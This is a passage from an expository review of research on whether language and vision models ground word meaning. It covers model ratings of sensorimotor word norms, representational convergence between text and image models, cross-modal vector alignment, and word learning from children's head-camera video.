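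### Four chatbots as raters

Researchers can also ask a model for the ratings directly. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which learned from text, and GPT-4 and Gemini, which they describe as trained on images too. They used about 4,442 words that appear in both the Lancaster and Glasgow norms. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated words on scales that don't refer to a sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or large something is, or how easy it is to imagine.

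When given the Lancaster instructions, the models kept replying that they had no body and so couldn't experience anything. The researchers therefore changed the question from how much "you" experience something to how much "human beings" do. The new question is about people, and a model can learn a lot about people from text.

Xu and colleagues correlated each model's ratings with individual people's ratings, and people's ratings with one another's. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no good evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

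| Kind of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (7 scales) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6 scales) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5 scales) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agreement clearly falls from the top row to the bottom. But GPT-4's results don't fit the paper's title well. For sight, touch and hand or arm actions, its ratings agreed with a person's slightly more than another person's did. When the researchers compared whole profiles, the two GPT models' agreement with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensorimotor scales, but 0.21 lower for movement. Only the two Google models had sharply lower agreement for both the senses and movement.

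Agreeing with a person as well as another person would is also an easier standard to meet than it sounds, because individual ratings are noisy. Suppose any two people's ratings correlate at 0.5 and their quirks are independent. The average of a very large group would then correlate with each person at √0.5, or about 0.71. A model that correlated at 0.5 with each person would meet the standard, but it would correlate with the group average at only 0.71 and so account for just half of the variation in the average ratings.

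Xu and colleagues suggest that models do worst on movement either because people seldom write about it or because understanding it depends more on having a body. The wording of the question could also matter. GPT-4's ratings correlated 0.66 with people's for hand and arm actions in the Lancaster norms, but 0.88 on a separate set of ratings about grasping. It is easier to say whether someone can grasp a cup than how much people experience "cup" by moving their arms.

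### Whether learning from images helped

Xu and colleagues also looked for signs that image training had made GPT-4's ratings more like people's. For each of the 18 scales, they calculated how strongly people's ratings correlated with their ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a thing is to imagine and 0.01 for taste. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 in matching people's ratings was larger on scales that correlated more strongly with sight, and this correlation accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini compared with PaLM 2, it accounted for 26%.

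Image training could produce this pattern, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images. GPT-4 also improved on taste, which photographs do not capture. GPT-3.5's agreement with people on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, while GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. Xu and colleagues add that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. Training on images is therefore probably not necessary for this level of agreement.

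Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, compared GPT-4's and GPT-4o's ratings of 3,611 words from the Lancaster norms. GPT-4o also handles sound and video, but its ratings were no closer to people's overall. This evidence is also indirect, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed how the two models differ.

A better comparison uses a text-only model and a vision-language model built from it. Yang, Wang and colleagues made this comparison in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (October 2025), using 1,400 multiple-choice questions without images. One asks whether a person standing with their hands behind their back has their elbows above or below their hips. Across four pairs of models, the vision-language models scored an average of 2.3 percentage points higher. Yang and colleagues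 conclude that image training gave no clear advantage. Still, the vision-language model scored higher in all four pairs, and the average gain was 2.7 points on the visual questions compared with 1.4 on the others, so a small benefit is possible.

The test's overall scores are hard to interpret because they combine questions that seem to test different skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model with the highest overall score, got 92% on questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, where people got 88%, but 60% on visual questions, where people got 85%. This is probably because many visual questions require imagining a change, such as cutting a figure 3 in half horizontally and saying which way the lower part opens. The other questions mostly compare familiar things that people often write about, such as which fruit has the roughest skin. The model is unlikely to know more about taste than about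 sight, since it takes images as input but can't taste.

Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A failure of Imagination*, tested whether models can imagine a picture from the code that draws it. They wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line, and shuffled the lines so that the sides of one shape were scattered through the code. A model had to count each kind of shape from either the finished picture or the code. Vision-language models from the Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families did far better with the picture. With only the code, they did no better than the text-only models they were built from, and probes found no more visual structure in their vectors.

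The researchers then trained a vision-language model to compute, from the code alone, the vectors it would have computed if it had also been given the picture. Its counting from code improved substantially, although this training never included the counts. So visual representations can help with a problem posed in words, but training a model to answer questions about pictures did not lead it to use them that way. However, few people could count trapeziums from a list of coordinates without a pencil, so failing at this task is weak evidence that someone doesn't know what "trapezium" means.

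### Training a model on human ratings

If images do little to improve a model's ratings, training it on people's ratings might do more. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images. A typical prompt asked it to act as a native English speaker and rate, with a single number from 0 to 5, how strongly people experience "apple" by seeing. The researchers trained one version on English ratings of 2,358 words on all eleven scales, and another on Dutch ratings of the same concepts on the six sensory scales. They then tested both on 1,572 other concepts, using representational similarity analysis to compare the models' profiles with people's.

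| Training | Similarity to people, English words | Similarity to people, Dutch words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 0.125 |
| English ratings | 0.724 | 0.641 |
| Dutch ratings | 0.577 | 0.721 |

The gains were large and carried over between the languages. Training on Dutch sensory ratings improved the model's English ratings for movement from 0.105 to 0.345, although the training data included no movement ratings.

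A third version was trained on 800 of Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions. Its ratings improved little, and on five of the eleven scales it did no better than the untrained model. Yet Yang and colleagues found that training GPT-4o-mini on their questions raised its accuracy on unseen ones from 58% to 79%. Training on the questions evidently improved answers to questions much more than ratings.

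These results could mean that fine-tuning uncovered knowledge already in the model, or that the model learned how to use a rating scale. Both seem partly right. The model gave good ratings for words that were not in the fine-tuning data, so whatever distinguishes "shouter" from "breakfast" must have been in the model already. Chen and colleagues' result supports this, since a simple formula could approximate people's ratings fairly well from text-only vectors. Fine-tuning added the connection between that information and the eleven scales.

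Wu and colleagues describe the change as a reorganisation of the model's representations, but the profiles they compared consist of the model's ratings, not its internal vectors. Comparing ratings can't show whether the training changed what the model represents about shouters or only how it turns this into numbers. The poor results from question training fit the second explanation better, because richer representations of the words should have helped with both tasks.

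Before training, the model's ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. Rating all the words too high or too low can't explain this, because it wouldn't change their order. The model either ordered the words in a way unrelated to people's ratings or gave so many of them the same number that little order was left. It had the relevant information, since training on the English ratings raised the correlation on every scale to at least 0.56. So a model that accepts images and has information about how visible things are can still fail completely when asked to rate them.

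Model size may be part of the reason. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, taste and emotion. On the sensory scales, ratings from the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 correlated with people's ratings at −0.09, compared with 0.70 for the 27-billion version. For the text-only Llama 3.1, the correlation rose from −0.16 at 8 billion parameters to 0.73 at 70 billion. Training on images didn't make up for small size. At 8 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.81 for the text-only Qwen3 and 0.30 for its vision-language counterpart, although other differences in their training could explain this.

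### What a correct rating can establish

Agreement with sensorimotor norms can't show that a model has sensorimotor grounding. Lee and colleagues point out that models may match people's ratings by reasoning from language alone. Someone born without a sense of smell could do the same, correctly rating "coffee" high for smell and "justice" low, much as blind people know about colours.

Rating words well is also only weak evidence of referential grounding. To rate "lemon" high for taste, a model needs some information about lemons, which is one of Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions, but it never has to apply the word to anything. The eleven ratings also describe a lemon only very roughly. Limes presumably have almost the same ratings, so a model could rate both words perfectly without being able to tell the fruits apart.

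Low agreement is just as hard to interpret, because the wording of the question, the size of the model or a few thousand training examples can change it so much. Ratings are more useful for finding out which kinds of sensory information text carries. The most likely real weakness is movement. In the ratings that Chlapanis and colleagues collected, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading model in early 2026, scored 0.88 on the sensory scales but only 0.12 on the movement scale, and larger models did not consistently do better on it. But only one scale covered movement, so an unusual reading of that question could account for much of the gap.

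### Sensory detail that nobody asks for

Chlapanis and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't mention the senses. They asked the same 21 models for four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe, a concert or creativity. Another model sorted the answers into four kinds: sensory or bodily, emotional, social, and purely verbal. The researchers then checked whether the models gave each kind of answer for the same words as people did.

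The highest correlation was about 0.37, and larger models did no better than small ones. Models gave too many verbal associations and too few emotions. In a second study, with different words and categories, the highest correlation was 0.36 for abstract words and between 0.29 and 0.53 for concrete ones. By contrast, the best model reached 0.76 on the rating task. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover these aspects of meaning when asked about them, but don't bring them up as people do.

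They compare the 0.37 with an estimated human ceiling of 0.97, and the 0.36 with 0.91. These ceilings are for one large group of people compared with another, so the gap looks larger than it would if the ceiling were for one person compared with a group. The second study had about 30 people per word. If r is the correlation between two individuals, the correlation between two groups of 30 is 30r / (1 + 29r). Setting this to 0.91 gives an r of about 0.25. One person's answers would then correlate with the group's at √(0.25 × 0.91), or about 0.48. The best model's 0.36 is still lower than that, even with its answers averaged over ten attempts, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 0.36 and 0.91.

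The remaining gap may also have more to do with chatbots' habits of answering than with the meaning of words. Developers train chatbots to give informative answers, so a chatbot asked about "justice" may list "law" and "fairness". Someone filling in a psychologist's questionnaire has less reason to leave out a personal experience, such as being cheated by a referee.

An older kind of experiment gives people less chance to choose what to mention. In the picture task that Trott's essay describes, people recognise a drawing of a nail more quickly when its angle matches the one implied by a preceding sentence. In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024) adapted this task for ImageBind, a model that places text, images and sounds in one space of vectors. For example, they measured whether its vector for a sentence about an eagle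 in the sky was closer to its vector for a picture of an eagle with outstretched wings than to its vector for one with folded wings.

Matching pairs were closer for shape and colour, though often by only about 0.01. They were not reliably closer for orientation, apparent size or loudness. ImageBind could distinguish a horizontal object from a vertical one in a picture, but its vector for "He hammered the nail into the wall" didn't reliably resemble its vector for "The nail was horizontal".

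GPT-2 can't process images, so Jones and colleagues tested it only on pairs of sentences like these, and it showed no effect for any feature. They say this is consistent with images being crucial for such sensitivity. However, the difference between GPT-2 and ImageBind on the sentence pairs was not statistically reliable, and GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a large text-only model can infer.

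They also reanalysed reaction times from earlier experiments, in which people were about 47 milliseconds slower when the picture didn't match the sentence. If people do the task much as ImageBind does, its similarity scores should account for the delay. The scores helped predict how quickly people responded to differences in shape. But even with the scores taken into account, people were slower on mismatched pictures in every set of experiments, so something more than the similarity ImageBind measures was slowing them down.

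## Comparing the geometry of language models and vision models

ImageBind learned from images and text together, so its training could have created any match between how it represents sentences and pictures. Comparing a language model trained only on text with a vision model trained only on images avoids this problem. If both models arrange the same things in the same way, neither can have learned the arrangement from the other.

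*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same world, and a good enough learner could recover the world's structure from either.

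Huh and colleagues support the idea with a proof for a simplified world. Suppose a lemon and a fish each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 4%. If they appeared independently, they would be together in only 1% of scenes, so they co-occur four times as often as expected by chance. The natural logarithm of this ratio, here 1.39, is the pair's pointwise mutual information. Huh and colleagues show that one family of learning methods produces vectors whose similarity equals this number, apart from a constant. If every scene had exactly one photograph and one description, the ratio would be the same in the photographs and the descriptions, so a learner trained on each would learn the same similarities.

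Real descriptions leave things out. If people don't mention the lemon in half the scenes where it lies beside a fish, "lemon" appears in 8% of descriptions, both words appear in 2%, and the number falls from 1.39 to 0.92. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't cover such cases, and that some sentences, such as "I believe in the freedom of speech", have no obvious picture.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* defends the idea that models share a structure but objects to the Platonic reading of it. It argues that the supposed end point of convergence is a probability distribution over events, which isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. Huh and colleagues could reply that models converge on a representation of the distribution. Either way, researchers have to measure real models to find out how similar they are.

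### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues gave pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each picture and its caption, they found the nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many the two models had in common. Here is an invented example with five pictures and two neighbours for each.

| Item | Two nearest pictures | Two nearest captions | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
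| Dog on grass | wolf, football match | wolf, polar bear | 1 |
| Wolf in snow | polar bear, dog | dog, polar bear | 2 |
| Polar bear in snow | wolf, snowman | wolf, dog | 1 |
| Football match on grass | dog, wolf | snowman, dog | 1 |
| Snowman in snow | polar bear, wolf | football match, polar bear | 1 |

The models share 6 of 10 possible neighbours, an overlap of 0.6. This is barely better than chance, because picking two neighbours at random from the four other items would give 0.5 on average.

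The real test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and ten neighbours for each, so the chance level was about 0.01. The overlap reached only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap from a full overlap of 1 is noise or a real difference between the models. They put more weight on the finding that language models that were better at predicting text tended to overlap more with vision models. More detailed captions also raised the overlap.

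### Corrected baselines and larger collections

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Some measures, such as kernel alignment, compare the whole arrangement of vectors instead of the overlap between neighbours, and they give unrelated models higher scores when the vectors have more dimensions. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best pair, so deeper models have more chances to match by luck.

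In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) correct for both problems. They shuffle the captions many times, so that captions and pictures no longer match, and repeat the whole search for the best pair of layers after each shuffle. The score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed becomes the new zero. If that score is 0.30, for example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.14.

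After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its kernel alignment with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As ability rose, the language models' nearest neighbours increasingly matched those of the vision models, but the distances between items did not. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only on which items are near each other.

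Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even this is too generous, because the ten nearest items out of 1,024 may not be very near. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but most items shared no neighbours. The overlap between two vision models, or between two language models, stayed between 0.35 and 0.62.

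The overlap didn't fall as the collection grew when the comparison always used the nearest 1% as neighbours, which is about the same share as ten out of 1,024. Gröger and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with this one, but it concerns broad categories more than close neighbours.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and images share coarse structure but not fine structure, though some of their figures suggest that some fine structure carries over when the captions describe it. They applied representational similarity analysis to ImageNet photographs with long captions. Within single categories, where all the differences are fairly fine, the agreement between a language model and a vision model was 77–85% of that between two vision models. For all the photographs together, it was 51–58%.

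In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) also found that captions matter. They returned to collections of 1,024 items and used newer models.

| Models compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Text-only and image-only, Wikipedia captions | 0.143 at best |
| Text-only and image-only, clearer captions written by people | above 0.3 at best |
| Two models trained on the same kind of data | about 0.5 |

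Better captions also strengthened the link between overlap and language model ability. Koepke and colleagues had found that overlap stopped rising for recent language models when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. In Herbst and colleagues' data, the correlation between overlap and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed ones. It was still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so accuracy and visual content seem to matter more than length. But Herbst and colleagues used small collections, so their results don't resolve the objection about close neighbours.

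The overlap is weak evidence that models link words to things. In one comparison, some of the separately trained pairs scored higher than CLIP. Yet CLIP can choose the right caption for a photograph, while two separately trained models can't until someone supplies a way to translate between their vectors.

### Asking a text-only model to imagine

If clearer captions raise the overlap, a language model might raise it by adding the missing detail itself. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions to text-only Qwen3 models and asked them to imagine seeing, or hearing, what each caption described. Each model wrote a continuation, usually of 128 tokens, and the researchers averaged the model's vectors over those tokens. They measured the neighbour overlap with DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, and with BEATs, a model trained only on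 sounds.

Writing a continuation raised the overlap even without an instruction to imagine. For the largest model, the instruction to imagine seeing raised the overlap with the vision model further and lowered it with the sound model, while the instruction to imagine hearing did the opposite. Neither instruction helped if the model processed the caption without writing anything.

One caption described nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice wrapped in an omelette. Without an instruction to imagine seeing the dish, the model wrote about where it is popular, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a lizard species and a Korean–Chinese cultural centre. With the instruction, the model wrote about rice, omelette and shrimp, and the neighbours were other plates of food. But the instruction sometimes reduced the overlap with the vision model's neighbours. For a map of a place on Mars called Suess,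 it led the model to start writing about Dr. Seuss and Narnia.

Wang and colleagues also tested which features of the text were responsible for the overlap. Rewriting the continuations without sensory words lowered it. Adding ten random visual words to each caption also lowered it, which means the details have to suit the scene. Rewriting descriptions of sights as descriptions of sounds moved the vectors away from the vision model and towards the sound model.

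This suggests that the model was in effect writing itself a better caption, for which it must have learned from text what the dish looks like. But a cook blind from birth could write much the same description. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can learn "perceptually grounded representations from text alone", but they mean that the vectors are arranged like a vision model's. That arrangement doesn't require a link to any particular plate of rice.

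Wang and colleagues had a vision-language model caption the pictures in a set of yes-or-no questions, then gave only the captions and questions to a Qwen3 model. Asking the Qwen3 model to imagine seeing the scene raised its accuracy slightly, from 64.78% to 67.14% on 2,334 questions. Its accuracy on arithmetic and translation didn't improve, which suggests that the instruction helped specifically with visual content. A stronger test would compare this instruction with one to think carefully about the caption.

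### Matching words to things without examples

Every score so far depends on people having already paired the captions with the pictures. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard argues that a system could work out the pairing without them. As Xie and Alanwar summarise his view, reference is probably learnable from raw text because patterns of co-occurrence are stable across languages and across text and images. If words and pictures are arranged in the same way, a system can align the two arrangements and match each word to the thing it refers to.

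Søgaard imagines a radio with a one-pixel camera. It learns from talk programmes how colour words relate to one another, then matches this arrangement to the colours the camera detects. If this worked for words in general, a system could solve Bender and Koller's case of the unlabelled photographs, which they thought impossible.

Huh and colleagues expect something similar, and compare it with William Molyneux's 1688 question of whether someone born blind who gained sight could recognise by eye the shapes they knew by touch. They cite evidence that children given sight can't do this immediately but learn quickly. However, these children can look at a cube while holding it, which gives them many paired examples.

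In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023), Li, Kementchedjhieva, Søgaard and colleagues tested how closely the geometry of vision models matches that of language models. For each concept, they averaged a vision model's vectors for many photographs, and separately averaged a language model's vectors for the word in Wikipedia sentences. They used 70% of these pairs to find the rotation that best mapped the picture vectors onto the word vectors, then tested it on the rest. For example, if apples and bananas were used to find the rotation, they could test whether it also mapped pictures of lemons to "lemon".

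With the best pair of models, a correct word was among the 100 nearest, out of 79,059, for 64% of concepts, compared with about 0.15% by chance. The nearest word was correct for about 5% of concepts. As few as 297 example pairs gave results well above chance.

The fit between vision and language representations can be rough. The neighbours of a palm tree, for example, included "coconut palm" and "banyan tree", but also "palazzo", "palatinate" and "palmtop", presumably because they are spelled like "palm". Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear map can properly align existing vision and language representations. They attribute the mismatch to the data, so they don't expect larger models to remove it.

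Søgaard's argument requires matching words to images without any paired examples, so a method that uses a few hundred does not meet that requirement. Li and colleagues tried several algorithms that use no pairs, and all failed. The algorithms recovered the right rotation only when they started fairly close to it, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that enough random starts might succeed. Koepke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schnaus and colleagues that did match images and words without pairs, but only in restricted settings with datasets such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories.

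### Which point on the circle is red

Whether shape alone could ever be enough depends partly on its symmetry, as the shifted colour wheel suggests. There are 720 ways to pair six colours evenly spaced around a circle with six evenly spaced colour words. Only the six rotations of the circle and the six rotations of its mirror image keep all the distances the same. The shape rules out the other 708 pairings but gives no reason to prefer any of these 12, even if the distances are measured more precisely, and only two of the 12 pair "red" with red.

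Because real colours are unevenly spaced, the correct pairing of words with colours can fit better than the others. Suppose the gaps between neighbouring colours are 30, 40, 60, 90, 80 and 60 degrees. If the gaps between the words matched these exactly, only the correct pairing would fit perfectly. But a language model gets some of the gaps wrong. In the invented example below, the last column gives the colour gap that each pair of words would cover if every word moved one place around the circle, so that "red" was paired with orange.

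| Pair of words | Gap between the words | Colour gap, correct pairing | Colour gap, moved one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| red–orange | 45° | 30° | 40° |
| orange–yellow | 55° | 40° | 60° |
| yellow–green | 85° | 60° | 90° |
| green–blue | 85° | 90° | 80° |
| blue–purple | 60° | 80° | 60° |
| purple–red | 30° | 60° | 30° |

The differences between the words' gaps and the colours' gaps add up to 110 degrees for the correct pairing but only 20 for the wrong one. A program that picks the best fit would therefore match "red" with orange. Asymmetry identifies the right pairing only if the errors are small compared with the irregularities.

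A full vocabulary gives a system much more information for matching words to what they name. "Red" is also close to "blood" and "tomato", so a system that paired the colours wrongly would have to mispair "tomato" as well to preserve these relations. Some evidence suggests that text and images share the relevant irregularities. Huh and colleagues derived an arrangement of colours from how often they occur together in photographs, and it roughly matched the arrangements from text.

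But a larger vocabulary also brings new near-symmetries. Elms and beeches relate to almost everything else in the same way, so swapping the two words hardly changes the fit. Only small differences could show which word goes with which tree's picture, and those are the differences that noise most easily hides. The search also gets harder, since 100 words can be paired with 100 pictures in about 10^158 ways. So irregularities can make the correct pairing the best fit in principle, but it may not be the best fit for actual models, and a program may not be able to find it.

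### Whether a perfect fit would be reference

In *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, Eichholtz argues that matching shapes won't solve the grounding problem. He objects, among other things, that the alignment methods introduce what he calls "semantic contamination". The example pairs clearly do, because whoever chose them must have already known what the words referred to. The vision model can too, since Li and colleagues' best results came from a network trained to sort photographs into categories that people had labelled. But labels can't explain all of the results. For uncommon words, a vision model trained without labels still had a correct word among the nearest 100 in 55% of cases, compared with 64% for the labelled one.

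Eichholtz's other objections would apply even to a perfect match found without any examples. He argues that structural resemblance is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. The distances among six trees in a park might happen to match the distances among six towns, but that wouldn't make a map of the towns refer to the trees. The name "Aristotle" refers to a man it doesn't resemble. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related point that correlations between models can't settle which of several things a representation is about. The same problem arose with the frog's cells, which could represent either flies or small dark moving things.

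Unlike the match between the trees and the towns, the match between a model trained on millions of photographs and one trained on billions of words is not a coincidence. Li and colleagues argue that the two models have only the world in common. That overlooks the people who chose what to photograph and write about, but those people were mostly dealing with the same world too. The resemblance is therefore good evidence that a text-only model's vectors carry information about things, as Coelho Mollo and Millière require.

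Eichholtz also holds that the vectors can't have the right historical and normative relations to what they are supposed to refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière would dispute this, because they think training can supply such a history. Even if Eichholtz is right, a system that found the pairing unaided and then picked out elms in new photographs would have the ability that Putnam lacked. Bender and Koller would then have been wrong about how much a learner can get from unlabelled text and pictures. But the ability would belong to the combined system, and the language model alone would still have no way of telling which tree was the elm.

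## How small models link words to sights from paired data

Søgaard's radio would have to match words to colours without any examples. Children have an easier task, because people often name things that the child can see. If a banana is usually in view when someone says "banana", a learner that tracks these pairings could work out what the word refers to. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning. CLIP learned in roughly this way from 400 million images and their captions, far too many for anyone to trace a particular link between a word and a sight to its source. Such links are easier to trace in smaller models trained on data that researchers can inspect.

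### One child's head camera

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video supplied 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, but covered only about 1% of the child's waking hours.

One network turns each frame into a vector, and another turns each utterance into a vector of the same length. A contrastive objective trains the networks to produce similar vectors for a frame and an utterance from the same moment, and dissimilar vectors for those from different moments. The invented example below shows the cosine similarities for a batch of three pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

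| Utterance | Frame with ball | Frame with cat | Frame with car |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Throw the ball" | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| "Look at the cat" | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| "There's the car" | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The training procedure turns these numbers into a penalty as follows:

1. Divide every similarity by 0.07, a setting that exaggerates the differences. The first row becomes 2, 1 and 0.
2. Take the exponential of each number, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Divide the one for the correct frame by the total, 11.11. The result, 0.67, is the probability that the model gives to the correct frame for "Throw the ball".
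3. Take the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.41.
4. Do the same for the other rows, then for each column, where the task is to find the correct utterance for a frame. Average the six results.

The average penalty here is 0.61, compared with 1.10 for a model that assigns every match the same probability. The car is the weakest match, and raising its similarity from 0.07 to 0.14 would lower the average penalty to 0.46, so training tends to raise it. Words such as "the" occur with every kind of frame, so the adjustments to their vectors largely cancel out. "Ball" occurs more often when a ball is in view, so its vector moves towards those frames.

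Vong and colleagues tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures, and counted the picture whose vector was most similar to the word's as the model's choice. One test used frames from the child's videos, covering 22 categories. The other used photographs of 64 kinds of object on a white background.

| Model | Child's own frames | Objects on white |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Trained on shuffled pairs | 26.7% | 25.6% |
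| Trained with a random, fixed vision network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| Single-child model | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Classifier trained on labelled pictures | 81.6% | 90.7% |

The shuffled model is the most informative comparison. It was trained on the same frames and utterances, but with the pairings scrambled. It did no better than guessing, so the single-child model's success must come from the pairing between what the child heard and what the child was seeing at the time.

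The model generalised less well to unfamiliar objects. It scored above chance for 58 of the 64 words, but above 50% for only 16. Some of the 64 words were rare in the recordings, with only three examples each of "kayak" and "pizza", so the low average isn't entirely due to how different the objects looked.

The single-child model mistakenly associated "hand" with sand, because people mostly mentioned the child's hand when the child was playing with sand. A text-only model would be unlikely to make this mistake, because people write about hands and sand in different ways. The error shows that the single-child model links a word to whatever was in view when people said it, which is often but not always what they were talking about.

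### More children, and a child's view of the data

The child's-frames test drew on the same videos as the training data, so the model might have recognised particular scenes. Vong and Lake (2025) tested this in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* by training on different videos of the same child. Accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 56.9% for the original videos with the same automatic transcription. Memory for particular scenes can't explain this result, though both sets of videos presumably show some of the same objects, such as the child's crib.

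Vong and Lake also trained separate models for three children. On a test with 41 categories, the best models scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The lowest score was for a child whose parents often talked to each other about things out of view.

The original model went through its shuffled data up to 400 times, whereas a child lives through each moment once. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite Bowers's argument that this difference undermines any conclusion about how children learn. They therefore trained models on one child's recordings in chronological order. Without repetition, accuracy was 27.5%, barely above chance. A method that stored and replayed past events reached 43.4%, compared with 57.3% for shuffled training.

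That only partly answers Bowers, because the store could hold the equivalent of 60% of the video. Cutting the store to a fifth of that size lowered the method's best score from 45.0% to 38.5%, about one point higher than a simpler kind of replay scored.

A frame also contains much more than the thing someone names, so a model that uses the whole frame might match "crib" to the bedroom wall behind it. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, added a step that separates out possible objects and follows them from frame to frame. Accuracy on 15 categories rose from 70.2% to 72.8%. "Basket" and "foot" improved by 13 points each, but "ball" fell by 11. They trained each model only once, so the overall gain could be due to chance.

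Most speech around a child isn't about what the child can see. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, used CLIP to score how well each utterance matched the view from the child's camera in recordings of 19 children. They found a close match for 12.6% of adults' utterances. The share was near 8% in some families and near 16% in others.

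This may be why larger collections of children's video have sometimes given poor results. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained models on 863 hours of such video, and the models did little better than chance on a test that included rarer words, adjectives and grammar. The same kinds of model performed nearly as well as CLIP when trained on ordinary captioned images.

Poor vision could also be to blame. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations using 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. They kept the vision network fixed and trained only the word vectors and a layer connecting them to the images. With a vision network trained on about 1.7 billion internet images, the model scored 81.6% on pictures of 60 kinds of object on white backgrounds. With one trained on the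 children's video, it did far worse. The gap remained even when the test pictures came from children's cameras, so the internet-trained network's advantage wasn't just due to a closer match between its training images and the test pictures.

Accuracy also depended on whether the speech matched what was in view. Another AI model classified about 10% of the utterances as referring to something visible in the frame. Training on those alone raised accuracy from 81.6% to 88.8%, while removing them from the full set greatly reduced accuracy. Removing the same number of other utterances slightly improved it.

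The internet-trained vision network had learned from images without words, so every link between a word and a sight in Frank and colleagues' model came from the children's recordings. Training a good visual system took an enormous number of images, but linking common nouns to what it had learned took only a modest number of well-matched examples. Patel and Pavlick's compass result was similar: a few examples taught the model a lot once it had the structure.

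These results show that children's surroundings contain enough information for this kind of learning, at least for a learner that already sees well. They don't show that children learn the same way. One-year-olds have heard more speech than the model trained on, yet they recognise few of the tested words. They then learn much faster during their second year, but Frank and colleagues found no such acceleration in their models.

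In all these studies, grounding means that a word's vector is closer to pictures of the right thing than to other pictures. This is a modest form of what Marconi calls referential competence, and it covers mostly common, concrete nouns. As with CLIP, there is still the question of whether the vector also refers to those things. If training gives a vector the function of tracking whatever it helped to match, the vector for "hand" may have the function of tracking sand. The model would then be wrong by the standards of English but not by those of its training.

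### A concept with two tokens

Contrastive training explicitly rewards matching text with images, so it isn't surprising that the models learned to do it. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a link between words and scenes can also arise from next-word prediction, and where in the network it forms.

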